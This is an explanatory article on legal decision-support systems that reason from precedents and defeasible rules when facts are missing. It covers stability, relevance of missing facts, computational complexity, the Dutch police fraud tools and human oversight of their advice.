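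The rule can be strict, as in the case of a shop with a terms page, a fake payment option, four complaints and an unverified trustmark. If the trustmark is genuine, the completion is (1, 1, 1, 4), and shop A forces PRO. If it is not, the completion is (0, 1, 1, 4), and shop C forces CONTRA. The analyst therefore cannot store either outcome until somebody checks the trustmark.

Van Woerkom shows that two incomplete precedents can contradict each other later even if neither forces the wrong outcome on the other, so checking only for that would not be enough. Suppose one analyst judges a shop trustworthy because of its trustmark, without testing the payment option. Another judges an otherwise identical shop fraudulent because of its fake payment option, without checking for a trustmark. Neither precedent decides the other case, because each depends on a fact that is unknown for the other shop.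 But the precedents force both outcomes on a third such shop if it has both a trustmark and a fake payment option. Van Woerkom calls this an "inconsistency waiting to happen".

The possibility check detects the problem when the second analyst tries to store the fraudulent shop. One of the shop's completions has a trustmark, and the first precedent forces PRO on that completion. The shop is therefore Possible-PRO, so the analyst cannot store it as CONTRA yet.

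However, the check would not have stopped the hurried decision about the six-complaint shop. None of that shop's completions was PRO, so storing it as fraudulent created no contradiction.

### Conclusions that nobody has drawn yet

Sometimes the missing item is a judgement that depends on other facts. Van Woerkom gives the example of a judge deciding whether to grant bail. One consideration is the risk that the defendant will reoffend, which depends on facts such as the defendant's criminal record and education. At the start, the judge may know those facts but not yet have determined the risk. The judge may never need to assess it, because if the defendant has weak ties to the community and has failed to appear for trial before, that may be reason enough to refuse bail.

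*Hierarchical models of precedential constraint* (Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2026) extends the result model to cases where some facts are unknown. It presents four models, all of which accept incomplete information. They use either factors or dimensions, arranged in a single layer or a hierarchy. In a hierarchy, decision-makers can settle an intermediate question first and use the answer as a fact in the next step.

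For web shops, an intermediate question might be whether customers can trace the trader, which would depend on facts such as a registration number, a street address and a telephone number. If earlier decisions showed that a registration number and an address were sufficient, nobody would need to call the telephone number to answer that question.

Like the original result model, all four are monotonic when people add precedents. Van Woerkom and colleagues find that they are also monotonic when people add facts about the case, so new facts cannot cancel an outcome that the precedents already force. Stability gives a similar guarantee, that an outcome that follows from the known facts will still follow when the unknown ones come in.

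Van Woerkom's dissertation, which develops the same kinds of models, treats each fact as either known or undefined. Odekerken's sets can express more about a single fact, for example that a payment option certainly exists but may be fake.

### Possible is not the same as likely

Neither approach uses probabilities. Odekerken calls the uncertainty in the thesis "qualitative", and a value either belongs to the set or does not. The shop in the earlier example has a trustmark, a working payment option, four complaints and a terms page that a program may have misidentified. If the shop has no terms page, shop A cannot settle its case, so the shop is Unstable. It is Unstable whether the program is wrong half the time or once in a thousand times.

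The designers could remove the unlikely value from the set, and the shop would become Stable-PRO. But they would then have to decide how unlikely a value must be before they remove it, and the analyst would not see that decision in the stability status. The risk of excluding a true value also grows with the number of facts. If a case has twenty facts and each has a 1% chance of lying outside its set, the chance that at least one does is about 18%, assuming the errors are independent.

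Counting completions does not give a probability either. Half of the six-complaint shop's completions are CONTRA, but the terms page does not affect the status. The chance that the shop is CONTRA is therefore the chance that its payment option is fake. If nine out of ten shops like this one have a fake payment option, that chance is 90%. An analyst who cannot make the test payment would want to know this chance, but the status "Unstable" does not show it.

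Statistical methods can supply such numbers. A common one is imputation, which fills gaps with values estimated from the other records. Multiple imputation does this several times with different plausible values, analyses each version and uses the differences between the results to measure the uncertainty. Nouwens and colleagues used a much simpler form to fill the empty fields in the driving-licence records, basing the values on the experts' habits.

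Fraud analysts would have more trouble justifying their estimates. Standard imputation methods assume that whether a value is missing depends only on information in the records. But analysts may test payment options at shops they find suspicious, partly for reasons they never write down. Fake options would then be more common at tested shops than at untested ones, so estimates based on the tests would make untested shops look worse than they are. Fraudsters also change their methods, which makes old frequencies unreliable.

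Stability requires no assumption about why a fact is missing. If the true value is in the set of values considered, the advice on a stable case is the same as it would be with full information. However, the method treats many cases as open when a good estimate would have been enough to act on.

Machine learning has a close counterpart to stability. Karlaš, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information*, study classifiers whose training examples have missing values. They call a prediction *certain* if the classifier would give the same answer whatever those values were.

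Missing facts in past cases have opposite effects in the two methods. Karlaš and colleagues count a prediction as certain only if it holds for every way of filling the gaps, so additional gaps can only make certainty harder to reach. Under Odekerken's rule for precedents, one matching completion is enough, so additional gaps let a precedent settle more cases. Applying Karlaš and colleagues' standard to precedents would lead to the narrower rule, under which the hurried decision about the six-complaint shop adds nothing.

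Karlaš and colleagues also count how many ways of filling the gaps lead to each answer. The counts give more detail than a label such as "Unstable", but they can be converted to probabilities this way only if every way of filling the gaps is equally likely. For the six-complaint shop, that assumption would give a 50% chance of CONTRA, even if nine out of ten such shops had a fake payment option.

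## Which missing facts are worth checking, and how fast can they be found?

The shop with six complaints and no trustmark is Unstable, so the analyst has to find out more before the precedents can settle its case. Two facts are open, the terms page and the payment option, and the list of four completions showed that only the payment option affects the outcome. Nobody could go through every completion by hand for a shop with twenty open facts, so Odekerken and colleagues define relevance precisely enough for a program to find which facts are worth checking.

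### What makes a check relevant

A check rules out values. If the analyst tries to pay and finds that the payment option is fake, the value "works" drops out of the set of possible values and everything else stays as it was. The result is a *partial completion*, a version of the case in which each dimension keeps at least one of its possible values and may keep several. In symbols, *c′* is a partial completion of *c* if

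*V*ₚ(*d*, *c′*) ⊆ *V*ₚ(*d*, *c*) for every dimension *d*.

The six-complaint shop has three partial completions that are Stable-CONTRA. The payment option is fake in all three, while the terms page may be present, absent or still unknown. The version with an unknown terms page takes the least work to reach, because a test payment is enough. It is a *minimal stable partial completion*, meaning that restoring any excluded value would lose the stable status. "Minimal" refers to how much the analyst has ruled out, so the sets of remaining values are as large as they can be.

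Ruling out a value is relevant to a status if at least one minimal stable partial completion with that status lacks the value. For this shop, ruling out "works" is CONTRA-relevant. Ruling out "fake" is UNDECIDED-relevant, because the shop then becomes Stable-UNDECIDED. Both minimal completions leave it unknown whether the shop has a terms page, so looking for a terms page is not relevant to either status.

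Without the minimality requirement, almost any check would count as relevant. For example, the shop is also Stable-CONTRA if its payment option is fake and it has no terms page. That version excludes the value "has a terms page", so searching for the page would count as relevant, even though the fake payment option makes the shop fraudulent whether or not it has the page.

Odekerken and colleagues prove that a simpler test gives the same answer. Take a completion with the status in question and change a single fact. If the completion loses its status, ruling out the new value is relevant. For the six-complaint shop, the test gives these results:

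| Completion | Status | After changing the terms page | After changing the payment option |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 6) | UNDECIDED | UNDECIDED | CONTRA |
| (0, 1, 0, 6) | UNDECIDED | UNDECIDED | CONTRA |
| (0, 0, 1, 6) | CONTRA | CONTRA | UNDECIDED |
| (0, 1, 1, 6) | CONTRA | CONTRA | UNDECIDED |

Changing the terms page never changes the status, and changing the payment option always does.

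A check can be useful without producing an exact value. Suppose another shop has a trustmark and a terms page, and the police have between eight and twelve complaints about it. The exact number is uncertain because some complaints may be about a shop with a similar name. Shop A, the trustworthy precedent with ten complaints, settles the case if the true number is ten or lower, so the analyst only has to find out whether there are more than ten. Ruling out eleven and twelve is therefore PRO-relevant, but ruling out eight is not.

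### Whether the checking comes to an end

Odekerken and colleagues prove that if an analyst keeps ruling out values relevant to a particular status, the case eventually reaches a minimal stable partial completion with that status, provided that at least one completion had the status to begin with. Ruling out a relevant value always leaves a completion with that status, because the minimal version that lacks the value can still be reached. Each step also removes one of finitely many values, so the process must stop, and it stops only when the case is stable. The number of steps is at most the sum, over all dimensions, of the number of possible values minus one. For the six-complaint shop this limit is two, and one step is enough.

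None of this shop's completions is PRO, so there are no PRO-relevant checks, and an analyst who hopes to clear the shop with the existing precedents can stop looking.

However, the theorem guarantees less than it seems to, because it assumes that the analyst removes the right values. A real analyst chooses only which fact to check and can't control the result. If the test payment goes through, the check rules out "fake", and no CONTRA completion is left.

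An Unstable case always has a relevant fact left for the analyst to check. Such a case has two completions with different statuses. If we turn one into the other by changing one fact at a time, the status must change at some step, and the fact changed at that step is relevant by the test of changing one fact. So if every check establishes one fact for certain, the analyst reaches a stable status after at most as many checks as there are unknown facts. That status may be Stable-UNDECIDED, in which case the analyst still has to make the decision.

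### Two tests instead of 46,656

A program could find the stability status by working out the status of every completion, but the number of completions grows exponentially with the number of unknown dimensions. With six possible values per dimension, one unknown dimension gives 6 completions, three give 216 and six give 46,656. The program would have to compare each completion with the case base, and start again every time a missing fact is checked.

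The program can skip nearly all of this work by building two completions, one from the possible values that most favour PRO and one from those that least favour it. For the six-complaint shop, the best completion is (0, 1, 0, 6), with a terms page and a working payment option. The worst is (0, 0, 1, 6).

If the worst completion is PRO, the case is Stable-PRO, because every other completion is at least as strong for PRO and the a fortiori constraint gives it the same outcome. If the best completion is CONTRA, the case is Stable-CONTRA for the same reason. If both are UNDECIDED, every completion in between is too, because a PRO completion would make the best one PRO and a CONTRA completion would make the worst one CONTRA. If the two have different statuses, the case is Unstable by definition. The six-complaint shop is UNDECIDED at best and CONTRA at worst, so two tests show that it is Unstable,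 and two tests would also be enough for the case with 46,656 completions.

This shortcut depends on the model's assumption that a change in one dimension always favours the same side. Otherwise the worst value on one dimension could depend on the value of another, and the program could not pick each value separately.

Finding the relevant checks takes a little more work. For each precedent, the program fills in the new case's missing facts so that the case only just matches it. It discards redundant completions, then changes one value at a time in the rest to see whether the outcome stays the same.

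No completion of the six-complaint shop matches shop A, which had a trustmark. The completions that just match the fraudulent shops B and C are (0, 0, 1, 6) and (0, 1, 1, 6). The program drops the first because it is at least as bad as the second on every point. It then changes the payment option in the second from fake to working, which gives (0, 1, 0, 6). This result is UNDECIDED, so ruling out "works" is CONTRA-relevant. The program doesn't need to try removing the terms page, since that would only make the shop look worse.

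The algorithm lists the checks that are relevant to PRO or CONTRA and leaves out those relevant to UNDECIDED. The list still includes every fact that could change the status, because in any such change either the old status or the new one must be PRO or CONTRA.

### When neither value is worse

The two tests are enough only if every dimension has a single best and a single worst possible value. Yes-or-no facts and simple counts always do. The complaints dimension that accounts for retractions may not, because some of its values can't be ranked against each other, such as few complaints with none retracted and many complaints with some retracted. If a new shop could have either value, the program has to try both.

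Odekerken gives an example with six dimensions of six values each, where every dimension has two best and two worst values. The program tests 64 best completions and 64 worst ones, so it runs 128 tests instead of checking all 46,656 possible completions. The number of tests doubles with each added dimension of this kind, and twenty such dimensions in total would require about two million.

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the work grows with the size of the input, suggests that a cleverer algorithm could not avoid the doubling. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. Repeated doubling eventually outgrows any such power. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time.

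NP is the class of questions for which a program can check the proof of a "yes" in polynomial time, even if finding that proof takes much longer. Whether a check is relevant is an NP question, because one completion that loses its status when one fact changes proves that the check is relevant. coNP is the class of questions for which a program can check the proof of a "no" in polynomial time. "Is this shop Stable-PRO?" is in coNP, because one completion that is not PRO proves that the answer is no.

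The hardest questions in NP are called *NP-complete*, and the hardest in coNP are called *coNP-complete*. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield polynomial-time algorithms for its whole class. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it. Odekerken's results for precedents are as follows, where "totally ordered" means that for any two values of a dimension, one is at least as favourable as the other.

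| Question | Values totally ordered | In general |
|---|---|---|
| Which outcome do the precedents force on a fully known case? | polynomial | polynomial |
| Is any completion PRO, or any CONTRA? | polynomial | polynomial |
| Is the case Stable-UNDECIDED? | polynomial | polynomial |
| Is the case Stable-PRO, or Stable-CONTRA? | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is the case Unstable? | polynomial | NP-complete |
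| Is ruling out a value relevant to PRO, or to CONTRA? | polynomial | NP-complete |

A question stays easy if the program can answer it by checking one precedent at a time. To find out whether any completion is PRO, the program takes each PRO precedent in turn and looks, dimension by dimension, for a possible value that is good enough to match it. The dimensions don't affect each other, so the program doesn't have to go through every combination of values. The same method works when facts are missing from the precedents, which *Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete information for human-in-the-loop decision support* adds to the original theory. A precedent needs only one matching completion, and the program can find it one dimension at a time.

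Stability is harder to check because it may take several precedents together to cover all the completions. Suppose two trustworthy precedents both had a working payment option, but one had few complaints and no retractions, while the other had many complaints and some retractions. A new shop with a working payment option could have few or many complaints. Each precedent covers one of these possibilities, so together they make the shop Stable-PRO. With twenty dimensions like this, there are about a million combinations, and a single uncovered one would make the shop Unstable.

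The hardness proof uses this pattern, starting from the standard coNP-complete problem of deciding whether a logical formula made up of alternatives is true for all values of its variables. Each variable becomes a dimension on which the new case has one of two incomparable values, and each alternative becomes a PRO precedent. The case is Stable-PRO exactly when the formula is always true, so a fast general method for stability would also solve the logical problem. The proof works even when every precedent is complete, so the difficulty comes from what is unknown about the new case.

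To guarantee that relevance can be decided in polynomial time, Odekerken's thesis requires a total order on the possible values. A single best and a single worst possible value are not enough, although the first paper stated that they were. Suppose an analyst stored a precedent without establishing which of the two incomparable values its complaints record had, and a new shop's record could be anything from no complaints to many with no retractions. The new shop has one best value and one worst, but there are two ways it could only just match the precedent. With several such dimensions, the numbers of ways multiply together.

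These limits are unlikely to slow down the fraud centre, because its web shop system compares shops on factors, which are either present or absent and therefore totally ordered. Even the example with 128 tests is a small job for a computer. The limits would matter more for a designer who wanted many dimensions with incomparable values. Odekerken proves the limits but reports no running times for the precedent algorithms, so we don't know how many such dimensions a real system could handle.

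### What the list of relevant checks leaves out

Suppose a shop has four complaints, and nobody knows whether it has a trustmark, a terms page or a working payment option. All three facts are relevant. If the shop has a trustmark and a terms page, it is classified as trustworthy based on the precedent of shop A. If it has no trustmark and a fake payment option, it is classified as fraudulent based on shop C. Otherwise, its classification is undecided.

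An analyst who looks up the trustmark first needs at most two checks. If there is a trustmark, only the terms page still matters, and if there is none, only the payment option does. An analyst who starts with either of the other facts may have to check all three.

In an invented example, the trustmark lookup is instant, finding the terms page takes five minutes, a test payment takes thirty, and half of such shops have a trustmark. Two analysts each check only facts that are relevant at the time. The one who starts with the lookup takes 17.5 minutes on average. The one who starts with the payment and then looks up the trustmark takes 32.5, because that analyst also makes test payments at shops where the result turns out not to matter.

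The relevance of a missing fact doesn't indicate how much trouble it would be to check. A sample of the police system's advice in Odekerken's thesis comes closest to indicating this. The advice is that a shop seems trustworthy, that this would change if payments went to a foreign bank account, and that the analyst can find out by making a payment. The analyst learns how to check, but not whether checking is worth the trouble.

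Relevance also doesn't depend on how likely each answer is, so a check remains relevant even if there is only one chance in a thousand that it will change the advice. Odekerken acknowledges in the thesis that a list of relevant checks may become too long to be useful, and suggests ranking them by probability or by data from earlier use of the system, but leaves this to future work. A ranking would require the estimates that the method was designed to avoid, but a poor estimate would do less harm here than in the advice itself. If it only changed the order of the checks, the analyst would lose time, but the stability status would still be correct.

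If the six-complaint shop passes its test payment, it is Stable-UNDECIDED and the list of relevant checks is empty, because no further fact can make the existing precedents force an outcome. The analyst then has to judge the shop without a precedent, and might well want to know facts that are not on the list, such as whether the shop has a terms page. An analyst who takes the empty list to mean that the investigation is complete would stop looking for facts when the decision depends on their own judgement.

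The algorithm also searches only the dimensions that somebody has defined, so the newest warning signs are the most likely to be missing. For example, several complainants may mention that the shop's photographs come from another trader's site. If the system has no dimension for copied photographs, that fact will never appear on the list, however strongly it points to fraud.

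## How does the method work when legal rules decide instead of precedents?

The police intake tool checks complaints from the public against the legal definition of fraud. It uses *computational argumentation*, a formal method that builds arguments for and against a claim and works out which ones survive attack. Stability and relevance also apply to this method, but they are harder to compute.

### An argument for fraud and an argument against it

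In Odekerken's example of John's missing bicycle, the argument for fraud is that John paid, the tracking code may have been a trick, and he will probably receive nothing, since he has already waited three days. The officer counters that the bicycle will still arrive, because the postal company is on strike.

The officer's reply attacks only the inference from three days of waiting to "John will receive nothing", and doesn't dispute the payment or the tracking code. The argument for fraud depends on that inference, so attacking it attacks the whole argument.

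In 1995 Phan Minh Dung published a theory for deciding which arguments to accept by looking only at which ones attack which. It offers several criteria, called semantics. The police system uses *grounded semantics*, the most cautious of the standard ones, which works like this:

1. Accept every argument that has no attackers.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument whose attackers are all rejected, and repeat the last two steps until nothing changes.

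Nothing attacks the strike argument, so the program accepts it and rejects the argument for fraud. But suppose the officer calls the postal company and learns that it has no record of the tracking code. This supports a third argument, that no parcel is on its way, and this argument attacks the strike argument. The program accepts the new argument and rejects the strike argument. It then accepts the argument for fraud, because only the strike argument attacked it.

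If two arguments attack each other and no other argument affects the dispute, grounded semantics accepts neither. Other semantics allow a reasoner to accept one of them. Odekerken chose the cautious grounded semantics because the police should accept a claim only if it holds on every reasonable view of the evidence.

### Rules with exceptions

Dung's theory takes the arguments as given. *ASPIC+*, a framework that Henry Prakken and Sanjay Modgil helped develop, also describes how to build them from facts and rules. The police version uses only *defeasible* rules, which have the form "if these conditions hold, the conclusion usually follows". In symbols, a rule is

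*a*₁, …, *a*ₘ ⇒ *c*,

where *a*₁ to *a*ₘ are the conditions and *c* is the conclusion. An argument is either an established fact or a rule applied to the conclusions of smaller arguments. One argument attacks another by contradicting something that the other infers with a rule, either at the end or along the way. Established facts are immune to attack.

When legal rules decide, an exception is a second rule with the opposite conclusion. For John, one rule leads from three days of waiting to "will receive nothing", and another leads from a postal strike to "will receive something". In ASPIC+ these two arguments attack each other, so the program would accept neither if the rules were equally strong. The strike counts as an exception only if somebody ranks its rule above the waiting rule, because an attack fails when the attacker's last rule ranks below the last rule of the part it attacks.

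Another of Odekerken's examples has four rules about web shops:

- If a shop's address resembles that of a popular shop, it is a deliberate misspelling.
- If the address is a deliberate misspelling, the shop uses deception.
- If the prices are unrealistically low, the shop uses deception.
- If a trustmark company has registered the shop, the shop does not use deception.

With all four rules ranked equally, the claim "the shop uses deception" can have any of four justification statuses:

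| Established facts | Status of the claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unsatisfiable | There is no argument for it |
| Prices too low | Defended | The program accepts an argument for it |
| Similar address, but not a misspelling | Out | An established fact defeats the only argument for it |
| Prices too low, trustmark registered | Blocked | Two equally strong arguments attack each other |

The police need both "unsatisfiable" and "out" because a lack of evidence against a shop is different from evidence that clears it.

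### Questions that can still be asked

In the rule-based method, an unknown fact is a question that somebody can still answer, rather than a dimension with several possible values as in the precedent method. Odekerken calls the possible answers *queryables* and restricts them to basic facts, such as whether the complainant paid. "Fraud" is not a queryable because citizens can't be expected to know its legal definition, and because they could settle any case by entering the conclusion themselves.

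A knowledge state consists of the established facts plus any set of further answers that do not contradict them or each other. It may leave some questions unanswered. A claim is stable if it has the same status in every state the analyst or citizen could still reach.

If an analyst knows only that a shop's address resembles a popular one, the deception claim is defended but not stable. The address may not be a misspelling, which would change the status to "out", or the shop may have a registered trustmark, which would change it to "blocked". The answers relevant to making "defended" stable are that the shop has no registered trustmark, that the address is a misspelling, and that the prices are unrealistically low. The analyst needs the first answer and at least one of the other two.

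If the known facts about a web shop already force an outcome under the precedents, further facts cannot overturn it, but under rules with exceptions they can, because a conclusion may hold only until someone finds that an exception applies. A defended claim may therefore have good support and still be overturned by one more answer.

Stability is also harder to compute. The precedent method can often test just the best and the worst completion, but under rules the same fact can help either side. In one of Odekerken's examples, a shop pretends to be old, has a page on the review site Trustpilot and has few good reviews. It is suspect if it registered recently, because it lies about its age, and also if it registered long ago, because an established shop on Trustpilot should have more reviews. The claim that the shop is suspect is therefore stable, but a different argument supports it in each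 case, so a program that looked for one argument that holds in both cases would not detect the stability.

Finding the current status takes polynomial time in the police version of ASPIC+. Deciding stability is coNP-complete, even though every fact is yes-or-no, which would make the problem easy with precedents. Deciding relevance is harder still, because proving that an answer is relevant requires identifying a stable state that the answer helps to reach, and checking that this state is stable is already coNP-complete.

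The intake tool therefore approximates stability. Odekerken proved that any claim the tool labels stable is stable, but the tool can miss a stable claim and ask an unnecessary question as a result. It uses a similar approximation to identify relevant questions, but Odekerken did not test the accuracy of that approximation on other rule sets. Exact algorithms came after the tool's launch. Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ Under Incomplete Information*, found them fast enough on real-world data for online use.

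### From complaint to advice

The complaint about a PlayStation that never arrived shows how the intake tool works. In a simplified rule set from the thesis, a fake tracking code and a fake payment each count as a deceptive trick. Someone who has paid, has received nothing and has met with a deceptive trick is a victim of fraud. The tool then proceeds as follows:

1. The citizen describes what happened in their own words.
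2. The program searches the text for facts. Here it can find that the citizen has waited and that nothing has arrived.
3. A separate screen shows these facts, and the citizen corrects any mistakes.
4. The program builds arguments from the corrected facts. There is no argument for fraud yet, because the complaint mentions neither a payment nor a trick.
5. The program tests whether further answers could change the advice. They could, so it asks the relevant question with the highest priority, for example whether the citizen paid, and returns to step 4 with the answer.
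6. When no answer can change the advice any more, the program shows the advice with reasons.

A citizen who says they did not pay cannot be a victim of fraud under these rules, so the program does not need to ask about tricks. If a citizen did pay and the tracking code was fake, the argument for fraud is complete and the question about a fake payment is unnecessary.

Bex (2023), one of Odekerken's supervisors, explained the division of labour in a set of slides: the legal rules are known and the domain is limited, but interpreting free text requires methods that learn from data. The team tried machine learning for step 2 but settled on *regular expressions*, handwritten patterns that match particular wordings. These patterns miss unusual phrasings, so the correction screen is important. From step 4 onwards the program treats every fact as certain, so if a citizen doesn't correct a mistake,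 the advice can be stable but wrong.

The full system has 43 rules and can ask about 15 facts. If each fact could independently be true, false or unknown, there would be 3¹⁵, or about 14.3 million, knowledge states. The designers ruled out combinations that make no sense, such as a fake proof of delivery for someone who never ordered a package. This leaves 5,443,200 states and saves some citizens a pointless question. Odekerken timed the stability test on 160,000 sample states, and it took 1.7 milliseconds on average, however many facts were unknown.

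The tool can give seven kinds of advice. For instance, it may advise the citizen to file the complaint, or treat the matter as a civil dispute, or pass it to a human expert. Reasons matter most when the advice is not to file, partly because they may affect citizens' trust. The designers therefore worked out the smallest sets of answers that make this advice stable and wrote an explanation for each by hand. The tool shows the first explanation that matches the citizen's answers.

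According to the Algorithm Register, citizens can file a complaint even if the tool advises against it, and the police process every complaint regardless of the advice. The police also asked the research organisation TNO to study whether people could understand and use the tool, since it works only in Dutch and may be difficult for people who struggle with language or computers. The police followed TNO's recommendations on wording and design, according to the register.

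### What the 85% agreement measures

People used the tool more than 300,000 times between its launch in September 2019 and the completion of the thesis, or roughly 60,000 times a year. The only later figure, from Utrecht University's *AI and Law must take each other seriously*, is that it helps tens of thousands of citizens a year. In a poll shown right after use, citizens rated it 4.3 out of 5 on average. This rating measures satisfaction, since citizens usually can't tell at that point whether the advice was right.

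Human analysts assess the complaints that citizens submit, and Odekerken reports that their decisions match the tool's advice in around 85% of cases. Some of the disagreements are not the tool's fault, because the police may know more by the time an analyst decides. For example, they may have investigated the web shop after earlier complaints and judged it fraudulent.

Analysts' agreement with the tool is evidence of its quality only if they decide independently. If they copied its advice in half of all cases and decided the other half themselves, agreeing with the tool in 70% of those, overall agreement would be 85%. That figure would overstate how often the tool matches their own judgement. Odekerken writes that analysts typically do decide independently, and cites a field study of police staff in support.

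An analyst who never looks at the tool's advice still depends partly on the tool, because the complaint arrives with the tool's questions and the citizen's answers. If the tool didn't ask about something important, the analyst may not know about it. The analyst and the tool could then make the same mistake, which would count as agreement.

The 85% also covers only complaints that citizens submitted. If the tool wrongly advises a victim not to file and the victim follows the advice, no analyst sees the case and the error is not counted. To find such errors, the police would have to follow up with a sample of people who used the tool and then did not file a complaint.

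Before the launch, analysts found no criminal offence in roughly a quarter of complaints, so advising everybody to file would have matched their conclusion on whether there was an offence about 76% of the time. The 85% figure is therefore less impressive than it would be if fraud and non-fraud were equally common. The comparison is rough, since the tool distinguishes more kinds of advice and probably changes which complaints come in.

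### The trouble with counterarguments

The designers wrote the rules with experts from the fraud centre and the Public Prosecution Service. Odekerken reports that the rules for fraud were fairly straightforward, but the rules for counterarguments were harder. Experts without a background in logic could not easily foresee what effect a counterargument would have, and it was often unclear which step of an argument it should target.

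For completed fraud, police policy requires the complainant to have waited at least five days after the promised delivery date, so the police have a reason to turn down a complaint made earlier. When the police extended the tool to attempted fraud, in which the buyer sees through the trick in time and doesn't pay, the experts found it hard to decide whether the same reason should count against those complaints too. If the rule attacks the conclusion "accept the complaint", it blocks both kinds of complaint. If it attacks only the argument for completed fraud, complaints about attempts can still be accepted.

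To deal with such problems, the team built a display that shows how adding or removing a fact changes the status of every claim, which helped the software developers as well. It also asked the experts to classify sample sets of facts as fraud, attempted fraud or a case that needed more information. This second method is close to reasoning from precedents, since the experts judged concrete cases and the designers looked for rules that fit those judgments.

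A missing counterargument is more dangerous than an unnecessary one, because the stability test covers only exceptions that somebody has written down. Without a rule about postal strikes, the program would never ask John about a strike and could declare the claim of fraud stable. Some exceptions also depend on facts that a complainant cannot know. Security Management describes dozens of complaints against a web shop that sold air conditioners during a heat wave and could not deliver because its supplier in China had let it down. The shop had broken its contracts but had not set out to deceive anyone, and its customers had little way of knowing that.

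The police version treats all 43 rules as settled. *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (2025) extends ASPIC+ to rules that may or may not hold. Such an extension could represent the open question about attempted fraud and show which complaints the answer would affect.

### Applications to the European Court of Human Rights

The Dutch police have also tried argumentation on other tasks. *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues, 2023) mentions a search system for types of crime and a flexible to-do list for officers. *Tackling the Backlog* (Atkinson, Bareham and colleagues) describes two related tools that a group at the University of Liverpool has built for the European Court of Human Rights.

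The Court had more than 60,000 pending applications in 2021, and it declares about 90% of all applications inadmissible. One tool helps applicants fill in the form and advises them whether to submit it, and the other helps the Court's lawyers check whether an application is admissible. Both use the same model, a tree with the outcome at the top, legal issues below it and increasingly specific factors below those. Each point in the tree has ranked rules for accepting or rejecting it, and a default that reflects who bears the burden of proof.

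The tree has 87 points and 74 yes-or-no questions. As in the police tool, users answer only the questions that are still relevant given their earlier answers, and the questions stop once the model can reach a recommendation. If the recommendation is negative, users also see the point that caused it and the points around it. In one example, the applicant was a direct victim of a violation but lost victim status by receiving adequate redress.

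However, the model cannot explain why the redress was adequate, because the user supplied that judgement when answering a question. The police tool asks mostly about plain events such as a payment, while some of the Liverpool questions require legal judgement. The pilot assumed that applicants would have legal advice, and Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge that applicants without it would need simpler wording. To relieve the user of some of this work, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning for Reasoning*, trained language models to identify the factors from the text of a case.

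Atkinson and colleagues tested the admissibility tool's usability with three of the Court's lawyers and then with a wider group of 14. Almost all of the 14 found it useful, and most agreed that its explanations were easy to read and that it could save them time. These are opinions from a small group, and the survey did not measure whether the recommendations were correct or whether the lawyers noticed wrong ones.

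Accuracy alone is also not enough to judge such a tool. About 90% of applications are inadmissible, so a tool that rejected every application would be right about 90% of the time, but it would wrongly reject every applicant with an admissible case.

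## What powers does the human analyst keep?

In the police web shop tool, an analyst makes the final decision on every shop. How much control this gives the analyst depends on what the tool has already decided before the analyst first looks at the shop, and on how much work it takes to disagree with the tool.

SIDN, the .nl domain registry, has agreed to immediately disable any .nl shop that the fraud centre identifies as fraudulent, without further investigation, because more people fall victim to a fake shop every hour it stays online. This means that if the analyst wrongly identifies a legitimate shop as fraudulent, SIDN will take it offline too.

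### From a web address to advice

The tool starts from the address of a suspicious shop. Odekerken and Bex describe these steps:

1. A scraper, a program that downloads web pages, collects the shop's pages.
2. Other programs, called feature extractors, search the pages for features such as a trustmark logo. Some of them also query outside organisations, for example to ask a trustmark company whether it has registered the shop.
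3. An argumentation engine applies rules to the features to work out which factors the shop has. A factor can count in the shop's favour, such as an encrypted connection, or against it, such as a fake trustmark logo.
4. The tool compares the shop's factors with the case base, using the a fortiori constraint.
5. The analyst sees the advice (trustworthy, fraudulent or undecided), the reasons for it, and a list of facts that would change it.

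The third step is necessary because the extractors make mistakes. Suppose an extractor finds a trustmark logo, but the trustmark company replies that it has not registered the shop. Under the rules, the logo then counts as fake. If the analyst sees on the page that the image is not a trustmark logo at all, this observation overrides the extractor's result and the fake-logo factor no longer applies. Until somebody looks, the factor may or may not apply, so the tool treats it as unknown when it compares the shop with precedents.

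Odekerken and Bex give sample advice that suggests a test payment to check for a foreign bank account. In their example, an invented shop "seems to be bona fide", the police's term for trustworthy, because its Chamber of Commerce number exists and its VAT number is valid. The advice also cites an earlier shop as the precedent.

The sample doesn't include the advice that would follow if the money did go abroad. If the foreign account is a factor that the precedent lacked, the precedent no longer applies, and the shop's status becomes undecided unless another precedent forces "fraudulent". An analyst might expect the payment to settle whether the shop is fraudulent, but they may still have to decide that themselves.

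The sample also begins with a verdict, although the case is still open. In Odekerken's general method, the analyst would first see the status "Unstable". In the sample, the word "seems" and the closing lines are the only signs that the verdict is provisional. The 2020 version began with "Based on automatically extracted information", which the thesis version leaves out.

### The control problem

The designers warned about a control problem, in which an analyst fails to notice the tool's errors. This problem tends to get worse as a system gets better. An analyst who finds a mistake in every third piece of advice will keep checking, but one who has seen two hundred correct results in a row has little reason to check the next.

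When an analyst rules on an undecided shop, the decision becomes a precedent for the web shop tool, and Odekerken and Bex expect the tool to classify more shops as a result. As it does, the analyst's work shifts from judging shops to approving the tool's advice.

To counter automation bias, the designers have the tool point out possible mistakes and ask for manual checks. The list of facts that would change the advice serves this purpose. A request for a test payment is more useful than a request for approval, because the payment produces new evidence even if the analyst trusts the tool completely.

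However, the list leaves out anything the tool treats as certain. In the example rules in Odekerken's thesis, once the trustmark company has replied that a shop is not registered, no later observation can establish that the shop is on the company's trusted list. If the company's records are out of date, the tool does not prompt the analyst to question them.

### What the analyst can change

An analyst who disagrees with an extracted feature can overrule it, and the tool then recalculates the factors and the advice. The analyst can also add a new factor if they think the tool has overlooked something.

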